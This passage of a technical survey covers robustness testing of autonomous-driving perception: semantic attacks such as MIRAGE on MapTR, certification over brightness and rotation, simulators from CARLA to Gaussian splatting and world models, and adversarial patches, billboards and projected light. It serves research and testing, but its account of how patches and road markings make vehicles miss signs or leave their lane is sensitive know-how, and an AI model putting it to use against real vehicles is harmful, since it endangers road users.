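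Zhang, Liu and colleagues then retrained two of the detectors with pixel-norm adversarial training (PGD) and, separately, with four simple kinds of image augmentation. Each method gained less than 1.5%, so adversarial training helped against shadows and cracks only about as much as recolouring the training images. Their own method gained 4.23%. It takes regions of difficult images where the network's attention disagrees with the true lanes and pastes them into other training images.

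Accuracy losses poorly predicted the effect on driving. Road damage reduced the detectors' accuracy the least, by 2.59 points, but in closed-loop simulation with OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, it pushed the car more than 0.285 metres off its line in 92% of frames. The test covered only eight scenes. With a second driving system, based on a vision-language model, 77.5% of runs with the effects failed by the same measure, compared with 11.25% without them.

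LanEvil++ reports averages over effects that its designers chose and mostly applied one at a time. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues combined two groups of effects on the lane detector GANet, the average loss rose only from 7.5 to 8.9 points, but that average would not reveal a rare joint failure like the one in the running example. A pixel attack searches for the worst perturbation within a size limit, so a fair comparison needs a search over scene changes as well.

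### Searching for shadows and wet roads

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, ran such a search with a system called MIRAGE. They targeted MapTR, a network that draws a map of lane dividers, road edges and crossings from six cameras. MIRAGE uses a diffusion model trained on real driving scenes, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The model works on a compressed description of each image, called the latent code.

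MIRAGE starts from the latent code of a real scene in nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and adds a bounded change to it. It then adds noise, and the generator removes this noise over the last 6 of 20 steps, with the true road layout as a fixed input so that lanes don't move. MapTR processes the new images, and the gradient of its error flows back through the generator to the latent code. After 30 rounds, the scene has the same road layout, but MapTR's map of it is less accurate. An optional term steers the changes towards descriptions such as "a road with shadows" or "a wet road surface". The attacker needs full access to MapTR's weights.

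Wang and colleagues report that MIRAGE reduced the number of detected boundaries from 8.14 to 3.44 per scene across 100 scenes, a 57.7% reduction. A PGD attack on the pixels suppressed 72% of boundaries, but its perturbation bound was 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. When the goal was to create false boundaries, MIRAGE added 1.88 per scene, while the pixel attack removed 1.82 real ones. A printed patch by the roadside had little effect in either test.

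The attacks differed most after standard clean-up of the input. JPEG compression and median filtering smooth out fine noise, and diffusion clean-up adds a little noise and lets a generator remove it. The table gives the number of boundaries MapTR found per scene:

| Attack | Clean image | Attacked | After JPEG | After median filter | After diffusion clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel PGD | 8.14 | 2.28 | 5.45 | 7.01 | 6.99 |
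| MIRAGE | 8.14 | 3.44 | 4.35 | 5.12 | 4.97 |

Clean-up restored 54% to 81% of what the pixel attack had removed, but only 19% to 36% of what MIRAGE had. False boundaries were less durable, since diffusion clean-up removed about 78% of them. Wang and colleagues did not test a map network with adversarial training, so these results apply only to input filters.

It is also debatable how far these are scene changes, since the bound on the latent code is itself a norm, applied in a different space. In a trial on three scenes, the smallest budget suppressed 45.5% of detections at an image quality of 40.8 decibels. That corresponds to a typical pixel difference of about 2 levels, which seems too small to count as a scene change such as a wet road. The trial had no run with a budget of zero, so it is unclear how many boundaries disappear merely because the generator redraws the picture. At the larger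 budget in the main experiment, two vision-language models judged 80% to 84% of the images realistic, compared with 28% to 52% for the pixel attack and at least 96% for untouched images.

Two further checks suggest that these failures are relevant to real roads. MapTR makes similar mistakes on unaltered images, and when a simple planner was run on 150 of the worst cases, it left the road in up to 28% of them. The team also drew MIRAGE's ground patterns in chalk on a closed road. In one test the detected centre divider disappeared, and in the other a false crossing appeared. They report no control test with arbitrary chalk marks, which might also have confused the network.

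A latent code has no named coordinates, so searching over latent codes produces only a picture of the failure. An engineer still has to work out whether the shadow, the texture or something else caused it. A search over named parameters, such as sun elevation or paint colour, would show this directly.

### Proofs for rotation, brightness and other parameters

Instead of a pixel ball, certification can cover a family of image changes T(x, t), where t is a parameter such as a rotation angle or a brightness shift. It then proves that the model's answer is the same for every t in a range. A brightness shift of 0.2 moves every pixel by 51 levels, far outside the usual ball, but the proof has to cover only one parameter.

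One way to get such a proof is to test a grid of values and bound what happens in between. Suppose a detector reports a car when its score is above 0.5, and someone has proved that the score changes by at most 0.04 when brightness shifts by 0.01. The tester checks shifts from −0.2 to +0.2 in steps of 0.02, which takes 21 images. Every shift in the range is within 0.01 of a tested one, so if all 21 scores exceed 0.54, the detector reports the car at every brightness in the range. The hard part is proving the limit on how fast the score changes, since measuring it on examples isn't enough.

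Randomized smoothing also works here. The network votes on copies with random brightness shifts instead of random pixel noise, and the same formula gives the certified range, which is 0.23, or 59 levels, with σ = 0.1 and 99% of the votes. The argument relies on two shifts adding up to one larger shift, which is no longer exact when bright pixels saturate at 255. It isn't exact for rotation either, because turning an image by 3 degrees and then by 2 resamples the pixels twice and gives a slightly different picture from one turn of 5 degrees. A proof for rotation has to bound that error.

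These methods need a formula that turns the original image into the changed one. Such formulas exist for brightness and rotation, but not for lowering the sun, because the new shadows depend on objects and surfaces that the image shows only in part or not at all. A proof about sun elevation therefore has to include a renderer or a learned generator. Wang and colleagues cite one such attempt by Yuan and colleagues (2023), who certified networks against changes in the internal space of an image generator. This kind of certificate covers the images the generator can make, so its relevance to real roads depends on how well those images represent them.

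Certifying each parameter separately also doesn't certify them in combination. Separate proofs for sun, paint and wetness could all be sound and still miss the failure in the running example, which changing one parameter at a time also misses. A joint proof on a grid of 21 values for each of the three parameters needs 21³ = 9,261 scenes, plus a proven limit on how much the outcome can change between neighbouring scenes.

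## Turning scene parameters into sensor data: game engines, reconstructed scenes and generative models

Perception software takes in images and laser returns, so a simulator has to turn the values drawn by a scenario program into sensor data. The type of simulator determines which parameters a search can set and how closely the result resembles a real sensor's output. Game engines draw each scene from 3D models that artists have built. Neural rendering produces new views from a scene model learned from a recorded drive. World models are generative networks that produce future sensor data in response to the vehicle's actions. In the emergency-braking example, they give the tester very different degrees of control:

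| Scene parameter | Game engine | Neural rendering | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun elevation | Any angle | The angle on the recorded drive | A word such as "dawn" |
| Paint brightness | Any value | The colour of a recorded car, or an approximate recolouring | A description in words |
| Road wetness | Any value | As recorded | A word such as "rainy" |
| Lateral offset | Exact | Accurate to the error in placing the car | A requested layout, which the image may not match |

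### Game engines

CARLA, the simulator in the example program, runs on Unreal Engine, a video game engine. Every object is a mesh of small triangles covered with a material. For each camera frame, the engine finds the nearest surface behind every pixel and calculates its colour from the material, the lights and the viewing angle. It then adds shadows, reflections and camera effects such as glare and automatic exposure. For lidar, CARLA traces a ray along the path of each laser pulse, records the distance to the first surface and uses a fixed formula to weaken the returned signal with distance. The tester can add random noise and remove some of the points.

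A game engine renders the scene a tester specifies, such as one with the sun at 1.2 degrees and the paint at 0.93, and can reproduce it later. The engine also supplies the exact position of the stopped car, so the monitor can check the detector's output without a human label.

The engine simplifies the physics of light. A film of still water reflects about 21% of the light from a sun 15 degrees above the horizon and about 85% from a sun at 1.5 degrees. Engines commonly use a short formula that gives similar values, 24% and 88%. But whether a pale car disappears in the glare also depends on how rough the wet asphalt is, how the lens scatters light and how the exposure control reacts, and developers set many of these properties by hand. A search in CARLA could therefore find the failure in the running example at the wrong sun elevation, or miss it.

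A parameter may also affect only part of the simulation. CARLA's wetness setting changes only the camera images. Lidar returns and tyre grip stay the same as on a dry road unless the tester changes them separately, so a simulated car can stop as quickly on a "wet" road as on a dry one.

*DecoupleGS* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2026) argues that game engines are limited for testing mainly by the cost of building large, varied collections of 3D models, and by hand-crafted materials that look visibly different from real recordings. Some tools try to close that visual gap after rendering. *CARLA2Real* (2024), for example, alters CARLA's images to resemble those in existing real-world datasets.

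### Rebuilding a scene from a recorded drive

A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a network that gives a density and a colour for every point in a scene. To render a pixel, the software follows a ray from the camera into the scene, queries the network at many points along it and adds up the colours, giving more weight to dense points and less to points behind them. Training adjusts the network until the rendered images match the recorded ones.

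3D Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a large set of soft, coloured ellipsoids called Gaussians. Each has a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour that varies with the viewing direction. Huang, Azfar and colleagues (2026), in *Real2Sim*, give the colour of a pixel as

C = Σₚ αₚ cₚ Πq<p (1 − αq),

where the Gaussians that cover the pixel are sorted from front to back, αₚ is the opacity of Gaussian p at that pixel and cₚ its colour. The product is the share of light that gets past everything in front. Take the pale stopped car again, at brightness 242 against asphalt at 60. If the car's Gaussians are fully opaque, the pixel is 242. If the recording showed the car from too few angles and its Gaussians reach an opacity of only 0.7, the pixel is 0.7 × 242 + 0.3 × 60 = 187, and the road shows through the car.

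Graphics cards can draw Gaussians much faster than they can query a network along every ray. Huang and colleagues rendered recorded street scenes at about 28 frames per second on one consumer card. Speed matters because a search may need thousands of runs.

To make a scene editable, the software models the background and each vehicle separately. It stores a car's Gaussians in the car's own coordinates and computes their world positions as x′ = Rx + t, where R is a rotation and t a shift. Changing t moves the car, so a tester would use it to control the lateral offset in the running example. A tester can also turn, copy or delete the car.

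To simulate lidar, *URL-Sim* (Qian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also gives each Gaussian a reflected intensity and a probability that the laser pulse does not return, both of which depend on the viewing direction. The software traces rays through the Gaussians, and a small network refines the result. Most earlier splatting simulators for lidar handled only rigid vehicles. *URL-Sim* also models pedestrians, by attaching their Gaussians to a body model with a skeleton, and cyclists, by training a network to predict how their Gaussians shift over time.

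Lighting is the main weakness of reconstruction methods for a parameter search. A reconstruction normally stores the colour that a surface had under the recorded light, without separating the surface's own colour from the effect of the light. If the drive took place at noon, the noon shadows are stored as part of the road's colour. A tester can't simply lower the sun to 1.5 degrees, because the model has no parameter for the sun.

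In 2023, Yang and colleagues at the self-driving truck company Waabi presented UniSim, a NeRF-based simulator that generated new sensor data from a recorded drive. NeuRAD, by Tonderski and colleagues, modelled the sensors more accurately and improved image quality, especially for cars with cameras on all sides.

In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) then used NeuRAD to test driving networks in closed loop. They chose 14 recorded sequences from the nuScenes dataset and placed a vehicle from each recording on a collision course, with impact about four seconds away if the test car did nothing. The vehicle stood in the lane, came head-on or crossed from the side, as in the crash-avoidance tests of the consumer programme Euro NCAP. They ran every scenario 100 times with small random changes to the vehicle's position, rotation and speed. UniAD and VAD, two leading networks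 that plan a path directly from camera images, failed severely, although both did well on ordinary recordings. Ljungbergh and colleagues report that the networks' object detections were accurate.

### Perception models on rendered and real frames

For a tester, it is more useful to know how much a perception model's output changes when a rendered frame replaces the real one than how good the rendering looks. Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) measured this change on 111 nuScenes scenes in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* They trained NeuRAD on part of each drive and rendered the held-out frames, so every rendering had a real image from the same viewpoint. They then ran three object detectors and MapTRv2, the successor to the map-drawing network MapTR, on the real and rendered images. The scores below are mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 100 and falls with missed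 objects and false alarms.

| Model | Real frames | Rendered frames | Drop | Drop after fine-tuning on renderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 27% |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 24% |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 17% |
| MapTRv2 | 64.5 | 54.0 | 16% | 13% |

The renderer was the same in every row, but the loss ranged from a sixth to more than half. A simulator that is good enough for one detector may be useless for another, so each system under test needs its own comparison. Lindström and colleagues also scored how well each model's detections on rendered frames agreed with its detections on real ones, with 100 meaning perfect agreement. BEVFormer scored 77 and FCOS3D scored 46.

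These conditions were easy for the renderer because each view lay between recorded frames on the original path. A car that swerves to avoid an obstacle leaves that path. Lindström and colleagues moved the cameras two metres sideways and used software to shift the real detections to match. BEVFormer's agreement with its own real detections fell from 77 to 60 and FCOS3D's from 62 to 40, even though both models had received extra training on imitation renderings. MapTRv2's score fell from 59 to 40.

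The models themselves may cause some of that loss. Cars rarely straddle a road edge in the training data, so a network might handle such a view badly even with a perfect image. Lindström and colleagues found evidence for this by rotating the cameras. At 90 degrees, MapTRv2 scored 5.2 on a test with unfamiliar locations, and training on rotated renderings raised this to 17.3, although the test images were no better. Its score on real frames also rose slightly, from 26.6 to 27.5. The training may also have taught it to tolerate artefacts, and Lindström and colleagues say the two causes remain difficult to separate.

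They left out night scenes and heavy rain because no neural rendering method for driving data could reproduce lens flare or water spray at the time. The failure in the running example, with its low sun and wet road, might well lie in the part of the scene space they excluded.

### Inserting, relighting and repairing

Newer systems focus on edited scenes. DecoupleGS adds cars from a library of scanned vehicles to a reconstructed street. It aligns each car's path with the lane map and sets the wheels on the reconstructed road surface. To match the lighting, it averages the colours of the background Gaussians near the car, adjusts the car's colours with a formula that Li and colleagues fitted beforehand, and darkens the ground underneath.

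Removing the lane alignment increased the average position error from 0.05 to 0.48 metres, almost a quarter of the offset range in the running example. Without relighting, the car's colour differed from the correct one by an angle of 48.5 degrees in colour space, compared with 6.8 degrees in the full system. Li and colleagues say that reflections, cast shadows and light that bounces several times remain difficult, so glare on wet asphalt, which is a reflection, would be difficult too.

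Li and colleagues also ran UniAD on real frames and on renderings of the same scenes. Its average planning error was 0.76 metres on real frames and 0.82 metres on DecoupleGS frames, compared with 0.94 to 1.15 metres in three other neural simulators. This is encouraging, but two sets of plans can have the same average error and still differ from scene to scene. In closed-loop tests, UniAD's driving score was highest in DecoupleGS. Li and colleagues present this as a strength, but without a real drive for comparison, a high score could also mean that the simulator is too easy. The score fell from 0.725 in easy scenarios to 0.195 in extreme ones. The harder scenarios combined denser traffic with dusk and difficult light, where the renderer's approximations are weakest, so the rendered images may account for some of the drop.

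*Real2Sim* adds physics by treating each Gaussian as a particle with mass, which lets cars collide, deform and slide. Opacity and colour stay constant during the simulation, so a car spun around by an impact keeps the highlights it had before. Huang and colleagues show renderings of two recorded sequences but do not test a perception model on them.

Another approach repairs the images after rendering. *RealityBridge* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) lists four defects of edited splatting scenes: rendering artefacts, poorly reconstructed objects, mismatched lighting and flicker between frames. Its system passes the rendered video through a video generator, along with outlines and object masks to preserve the layout. On deliberately degraded renderings, the repaired frames were closer to the real video than those of six other methods, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 25.5 decibels against 21.9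 for the next best. In pairwise comparisons, 50 participants preferred its videos to those of four other methods 88% to 96% of the time.

Neither measure shows whether a detector reacts to a repaired frame as it would to a real one. The last stage of RealityBridge's training rewards the generator when an ordinary object detector finds the same boxes in the repaired frame as in the rendering. This protects the layout, but it could also discourage the generator from adding realistic glare that makes a car hard to detect.

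The clearest evidence that appearance alone can change a test result comes from Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cam2Sim*. DAVE-2, a network that steers directly from camera images, steered a research car along a 450-metre residential street in Munich while a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. The researchers then rebuilt the road and its parked cars in CARLA. DAVE-2 drove the virtual street with CARLA's own images and again with splatting images rendered from the car's position in CARLA.

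| | Real street | Splatting images | CARLA images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Share of the route completed | 100% | 100% | 20% to 23% |

Both simulations used the same virtual road and vehicle physics, so the images caused the failures. The splatting simulation didn't reproduce the real drive exactly either. In its runs, 67% of the points on the car's path lay outside the driving corridor, by about half a metre on average, while the real car never left it. The test covered only one street and one steering network, with three runs per setting, so it can't show how common these results are.

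Two smaller tests also support using images based on real recordings. *Sim-on-Wheels* (2023) inserts virtual obstacles into real camera images. A driving system given the same starting position and planned path stopped without a collision for both a real obstacle and its digital copy. *REAP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a parking network in a splatting simulator and then ran it successfully on a real car.

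### World models

A world model takes a few frames of sensor data, the car's steering and speed, and any conditions the tester sets, and predicts the next frames. It then uses those frames to predict the ones that follow. There is usually no explicit 3D scene, so the car can go anywhere, and the network generates whatever view its training videos make likely.

Waymo (2026) describes such a system, built on Google DeepMind's general-purpose model Genie 3 and adapted to produce camera and lidar data. Its demonstrations include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an elephant on the road. Recorded drives are unlikely to contain these, and an artist would have to build each one for a game engine. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would record.

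Engineers control the simulation with driving inputs, text, and a scene layout that includes roads, traffic lights and other road users. Waymo's examples for time of day are dawn, morning, noon, afternoon, evening and night. At 50 degrees north on an equinox, the sun stays less than 1.5 degrees above the horizon for about nine minutes after sunrise. A search limited to the setting "dawn" cannot move towards those nine minutes when scores improve.

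Waymo says that splatting breaks down when the simulated route departs too far from the recorded one, while its own model keeps "good realism and consistency". Lindström and colleagues measured a similar weakness in NeRFs. Waymo supports the claim about its own model only with demonstration videos. The Decoder, in *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, noted that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

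Most outside assessments of companies' models come from researchers presenting a competing method. Huang and colleagues write, without giving measurements, that GAIA-2, from the British company Wayve, still produces rendering artefacts, and that keeping several camera views and the geometry consistent over time is still an unsolved problem. Wu and colleagues tested NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer2.5, a generator that restyles existing video. It produced the most realistic inserted objects of the seven methods by one standard statistic, but its cast shadows were too weak, and participants preferred RealityBridge in 92% of comparisons. The test did not involve a perception model, so it provides little evidence about whether NVIDIA's system is suitable for falsification.

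For a tester, the more basic problem is that a world model may not generate the requested scene. If the layout specifies a stopped car 45 metres ahead, the generated image may show it at 43 metres or leave it out. A game engine gives the monitor the car's true position, but with a world model the only record of the scene is the request. Checking the image with a second detector would help, but it may make the same errors as the detector under test.

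### Failures that come from the renderer

A crash in a learned simulator may be caused by a mistake in the system under test or by a rendered image that no real camera would produce. A search that uses only the score cannot distinguish these causes.

Suppose the simulator in the running example produces a faulty image of the stopped car in 2% of the scene space, and the braking system fails on all of those images. The genuine failure occupies 0.1%. If the two regions don't overlap, random testing will find failures in 2.1% of runs, and one in 21 of those failures will be genuine. A guided search is likely to do worse. The faulty region is twenty times larger, and if the car is missing from the image altogether, the crash happens at full speed and gets the lowest possible score, so the sampler will tend to stay in that region.

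The simplest protection against rendering artefacts is to search only scenes that the renderer handles well. Ljungbergh and colleagues used only vehicles that the recording car had observed closely and from the necessary angles, and excluded pedestrians because their renderer could not handle bodies that change shape. They also mirrored each car along its symmetry axis to fill in the side that the cameras had missed. These measures remove many artefacts, but they also prevent the search from finding failures that involve pedestrians.

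Image statistics can help testers decide how far a simulated car may stray from its original path before its runs should be discarded. Lindström and colleagues found that two standard measures, LPIPS and FID, tracked the agreement between detections on real and rendered frames most closely. LPIPS compares a rendering with the real image of the same view, which does not exist once the car has left its path. FID still works there because it compares two collections of images without needing matching pairs. In their tests, FID rose from 52 on the original path to 77 at one metre away and 96 at two metres. Because FID describes a whole collection, it can't identify which of the runs at one metre contained an artefact.

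If a filter that judged single runs rejected 95% of the artefact failures and wrongly rejected 10% of the genuine ones, the remaining artefact failures would occupy 0.1% of the scene space and the remaining genuine failures 0.09%. Nearly half of the failures found by random testing would then be real. A guided search, however, would concentrate on the artefacts that get past the filter, since they still score as failures. Testing the filter on randomly chosen images therefore overstates how well it works during a search.

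Testers can also check what the perception part reported during a failed run. Ljungbergh and colleagues argued that if UniAD and VAD detected the other vehicle correctly and still drove into it, poor images are an unlikely explanation. This argument works for planning failures but not for perception failures, where the detector itself made the error and poor images may have caused it.

Fine-tuning on rendered images reduces artefact failures, as the table of Lindström and colleagues shows, but it changes the system under test. PETR's score on real frames fell from 38.6 to 35.1 after that training. If a carmaker ships the original network, the search has tested a different network from the one on the road.

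Rerunning each counterexample in a different type of simulator avoids this. In 2024, Biagiola and colleagues proposed combining two simulators in this way and called the pair "digital siblings". In the Munich experiment, the splatting images would have cast doubt on all three CARLA failures. But a failure can be real even when the simulators disagree. If CARLA produced the low-sun failure in the running example and the tester repeated it in a scene reconstructed from a noon drive, the car would brake in time because the second simulator can't reproduce the glare.

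## Placing patches, billboards and projections in the simulated scene

Some objects are placed in a scene to mislead the perception software. The best-studied kind is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make a network miss an object or report one that isn't there. The attacker controls only a surface in the street and can't edit the camera image directly. Distance, light and the camera determine how the patch appears in that image. A simulated test has to model these effects, and leaving any of them out can change the result.

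### From a picture file to an object in the scene

The simplest test pastes the pattern into a finished photograph, where it stays sharp and keeps its colours. In *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2022) objected that an attacker may be unable to produce such an image in the real world. Their tool puts the pattern into CARLA, where it undergoes the same weather, light and camera effects as the rest of the scene.

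In a game engine, the pattern is a texture, an image that covers the surface of an object. The tester sets the surface's size in metres, its position and its rotation. For each frame, the engine calculates where the corners fall in the camera image and stretches the pattern between them. With the 1280-by-720 camera used earlier, a surface W metres wide that faces the camera from D metres away is 640 × W / D pixels wide.

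A patch's size and distance determine how much of its pattern the camera can resolve. *CARLA-GEAR* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2024) used billboard patches of 3.7 by 7.4 metres with 150 by 300 coloured squares, each about 2.5 centimetres wide. At 60 metres, one pixel of the example camera covers 9.4 centimetres of billboard and blends nearly four squares in each direction. Each square fills a pixel only within 16 metres. If the billboard's centre is 8 metres to the side of the car's path, its outer edge leaves the picture at 11.7 metres. The camera therefore captures the whole pattern in full detail for about 4 metres of travel, or 0.3 seconds at 50 km/h.

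Motion blur removes more detail. During a 10-millisecond exposure, the car moves 14 centimetres, which smears the billboard's centre by about 2 pixels at 20 metres and 5 pixels at 12 metres. A patch on a stopped vehicle straight ahead hardly smears, because it stays near the middle of the image.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, found that CARLA's daylight bleached their patches. They considered modelling this effect but instead switched off lighting on the patch, so that it shows its own colours like a screen. To cover the remaining differences, they varied the colours slightly and added noise while computing the pattern. A patch computed without these corrections had no effect on the car, while one computed with them stopped it, so errors in colour and resolution can change a test's result. Because scene lighting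 does not affect the patch, it never falls into shadow or fades at dusk, which favours the attacker.

### One object, many views

A car driving at 50 km/h with a camera that takes 20 frames per second moves about 0.7 metres between frames, so each frame shows a sign from a different distance. A pattern may fool the network in one frame and fail in the next, so researchers report an attack success rate, the share of views in which the pattern works. They also optimize the pattern for its average effect over random sizes, angles and brightness levels, a method called expectation over transformation.

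Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* that earlier attacks gave equal weight to every size of the sign in the image, although these sizes are not equally frequent as a car approaches a real sign. The sign's size in pixels is s = fL/D, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, L is the sign's real width and D is its distance. At constant speed, the number of frames is proportional to the distance travelled, so the frequency of size s falls as 1/s².

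A stop sign 0.75 metres wide measures 12 pixels across at 40 metres, 24 at 20 metres and 48 at 10 metres. As the car approaches, the camera takes 29 frames between 40 and 20 metres and 14 between 20 and 10 metres, so the sign is smaller than 24 pixels in two thirds of the frames. Weighting all sizes from 12 to 48 pixels equally would give those views only one third of the total weight. If a pattern worked in 90% of the large views and 20% of the small ones, equal weighting would give a success rate of 67%, but the rate over the camera's frames would be 43%.

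An attack's success rate can include failures that the pattern didn't cause. Wang, Luo and colleagues printed stop signs with published attack patterns and filmed them on a real road in nine distance bands between 45 and 4 metres. Against YOLOv2, an old object detector, one pattern reached an average success rate of 71.2%. But the detector also never recognised an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, so the unaltered sign would score 66.4% by the same measure, and the pattern added only about 5 points. For attacks that hide an object, Yuan and Zhang (2026) avoid this error in *AdvScene* by subtracting the failure rate of the clean object, and they call the difference the attack gain.

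### Prints, billboards and projected light

Printers can't produce every colour that a screen can, so researchers often penalise unprintable colours with a term called the non-printability score. Yuan and Zhang varied the weight of this penalty from zero to five times their usual value, and the patches worked about equally well in their rendered scenes. They compared only rendered patches, so the result doesn't show whether the unprintable colours would have failed on paper.

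Simulating a glossy print requires a model of how its surface reflects light, as well as its colour. The print reflects the sky or the sun, and from some angles the highlight hides the pattern. An ordinary splatting scene keeps the recorded light, so the highlight can't move with the sun. *R-PGA* (2026) therefore uses a relightable form of splatting, in which each Gaussian also has learned properties such as roughness and base colour. According to *R-PGA*, most earlier work on physical attacks relied on low-fidelity simulations of objects and their surroundings.

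Splatting can also produce materials that don't exist. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes objects whose Gaussians show a misleading texture only from certain angles, which an ordinary print can't do. A tester who inserts a patch into a reconstructed scene has to limit how its colours change with angle, or the simulated attack may be stronger than any real one.

A rigid rectangle fits a billboard or a truck. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a CARLA test that used trucks for that reason. On a curved car door or a T-shirt, the simulator also has to bend the pattern and hide the part that faces away from the camera.

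Billboard tests can vary the angle of the sun as well as the position of the car. Nesti and colleagues tried five CARLA weather settings on three billboards, one lit from the front, one from the side and one from behind. The networks did slightly worse at sunset even without an attack, but the weather barely changed the strength of the attack. The team then ran its main experiments at clear noon. It had excluded night, fog, puddles and heavy rain because the networks had not been trained on them, so the tests provide little evidence about conditions such as those in the emergency-braking example.

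Projected light needs a different model, because a projector adds light to whatever already reaches the surface. The brightness of a matt surface is proportional to

ρ × (E_ambient + E_projector),

where ρ is the share of light that the surface reflects and E is the light arriving on it, in lux. Suppose a projector delivers 1,000 lux. On a sunny afternoon with 25,000 lux, it brightens the surface by 4%. At dusk, with 50 lux, it makes the lit parts 21 times as bright as the rest. Reflectance cancels out of that ratio, but it still determines how bright the pattern is compared with other objects in the image. Colour matters for the same reason, since a red sign returns little blue light. The projector also can't make anything darker.

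A game engine can treat the projector as another lamp if the tester sets realistic values for both light sources. An ordinary splatting scene has no separate reflectance by which to multiply the projected light, so adding the pattern to the image would make it equally strong on asphalt and on a white wall. Lovisotto and colleagues proposed projected attacks in *SLAP* (2021), well before relightable splatting was available for such tests.

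### Matched test sets in CARLA

CARLA-GEAR, a tool by Nesti and colleagues, creates sets of images that differ only in the patch. It has nine billboard scenes, three of them with two billboards, and one scene with a patch on the back of a truck. For each scene, the tool places the test car and other road users at random within fixed limits and takes 50 images. It then repeats those images with a random pattern and with no pattern. The random pattern is needed as a control because any large, bright poster might disturb a network.

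In six of the ten scenes, the patches had little effect on the measured accuracy of DDRNet, a segmentation network. The mean average precision of object detectors also hardly fell, although the images showed clear errors around the patch. Nesti and colleagues conclude that standard accuracy scores are poorly suited to measuring a patch's effect, partly because CARLA's labels are often too fine-grained. They also warn that CARLA's images differ visibly from real ones, and they had to adjust three of the networks to CARLA scenes before testing them.

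Other researchers can reuse the scenes, as *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) did with one billboard to test a defence. A shared scene makes defences comparable, but several papers may then run their tests on the same street in the same noon light.

### Patches against a moving car

Still images can't show whether a car would brake or swerve. The 2021 survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* mentions an early CARLA experiment in which black lines painted on the road misled a network that drives directly from images. It also notes that most attacks considered only one component of the driving software.

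Wang, Luo and colleagues fed the stop-sign detection rates from their road videos into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and a speed controller from OpenPilot. In each frame, the simulator kept or dropped the sign at random, using the detection rate measured for that distance. The car drove at 25 to 35 mph, with ten runs per setting.

None of the published attacks made the car cross the stop line in any setting where it handled an unaltered sign correctly. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, the YOLOv3 detector still found one of the altered signs in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker never lost the sign. New patterns designed for the distances that matter for braking raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points on average.

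The zero result applies only to stop signs and those patterns. With a published attack on pedestrian detection, the same simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs, and in 82% after a similar redesign.

The method may also make attacks look too weak. The simulation treated misses in each frame as independent, but real misses tend to come in runs because the light and angle change slowly. Apollo's tracker deletes an object after six consecutive misses. If the detector misses 60% of frames independently, it has a 4.7% chance (0.6^6) of missing every frame in any given stretch of six. If the same misses came in long blocks, that chance would be closer to 60%.

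Wong and colleagues ran their experiment entirely inside CARLA. They put patches on the road in front of three unmodified driving agents (NEAT, TCP and Rails) from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition. On a straight road, the patch stopped all three. They also tested TCP on a clean road and with a patch of random noise, and the car kept driving in both cases. Three repetitions gave the same result.

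Attempts to steer the car off course failed. The patch changed the direction TCP's network predicted, but the agent follows the GPS route when the prediction strays too far from it. With that rule switched off, the car left its lane. NEAT stayed on course even then, probably because of its controller. Wong and colleagues calculate that TCP's rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the test town. The study covers one straight road and one turn in a single town, and the agents use cameras without lidar, so it is better evidence about why attacks fail than about how often they fail.

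### Simulated and physical success side by side

Before the Pisa research group built CARLA-GEAR, its members Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) tested patches on photographs, in CARLA, and then on a printed billboard outdoors, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*. The attacks were notably less effective in the real world, and the team questioned their practical relevance for this type of network. According to the survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), patches computed by averaging over views were more robust in CARLA and outdoors, while patches computed without averaging did better on photographs. A ranking of patches based on flat images can therefore be wrong for patches on real surfaces.

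Some studies use scale models as a compromise. *RAUCA* (2024) tested camouflage textures for cars in CARLA under 16 weather settings used during design and 16 new ones. The researchers then stuck printed textures on 1:12 model cars and photographed them at different times of day. A model 2 metres away fills as much of the image as a real car at 24 metres, but the photograph doesn't include 24 metres of haze or any camera motion.

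The most direct comparison comes from Yuan and Zhang, who inserted patches into splatting scenes. They reconstructed seven scenes, each with one object such as a stop sign, a laptop or a book. The patch then became part of the reconstruction, with constraints that kept it attached to the object's surface. They also printed the same patch, stuck it on the real object and took photographs from many positions. For each photograph, they rendered the scene from the same position, so every physical view had a simulated counterpart. A third version warped the flat pattern and pasted it into the rendering. The table gives the success rate in percent for the whole set and for some of the eight groups of views:

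| Distance | Viewing angle | Physical patch | Patch in the splatting scene | Pasted pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0 | 53.4 | 47.2 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7 | 42.2 | 13.9 |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2 | 34.8 | 8.3 |
| All views | All angles | 45.3 | 46.0 | 51.7 |

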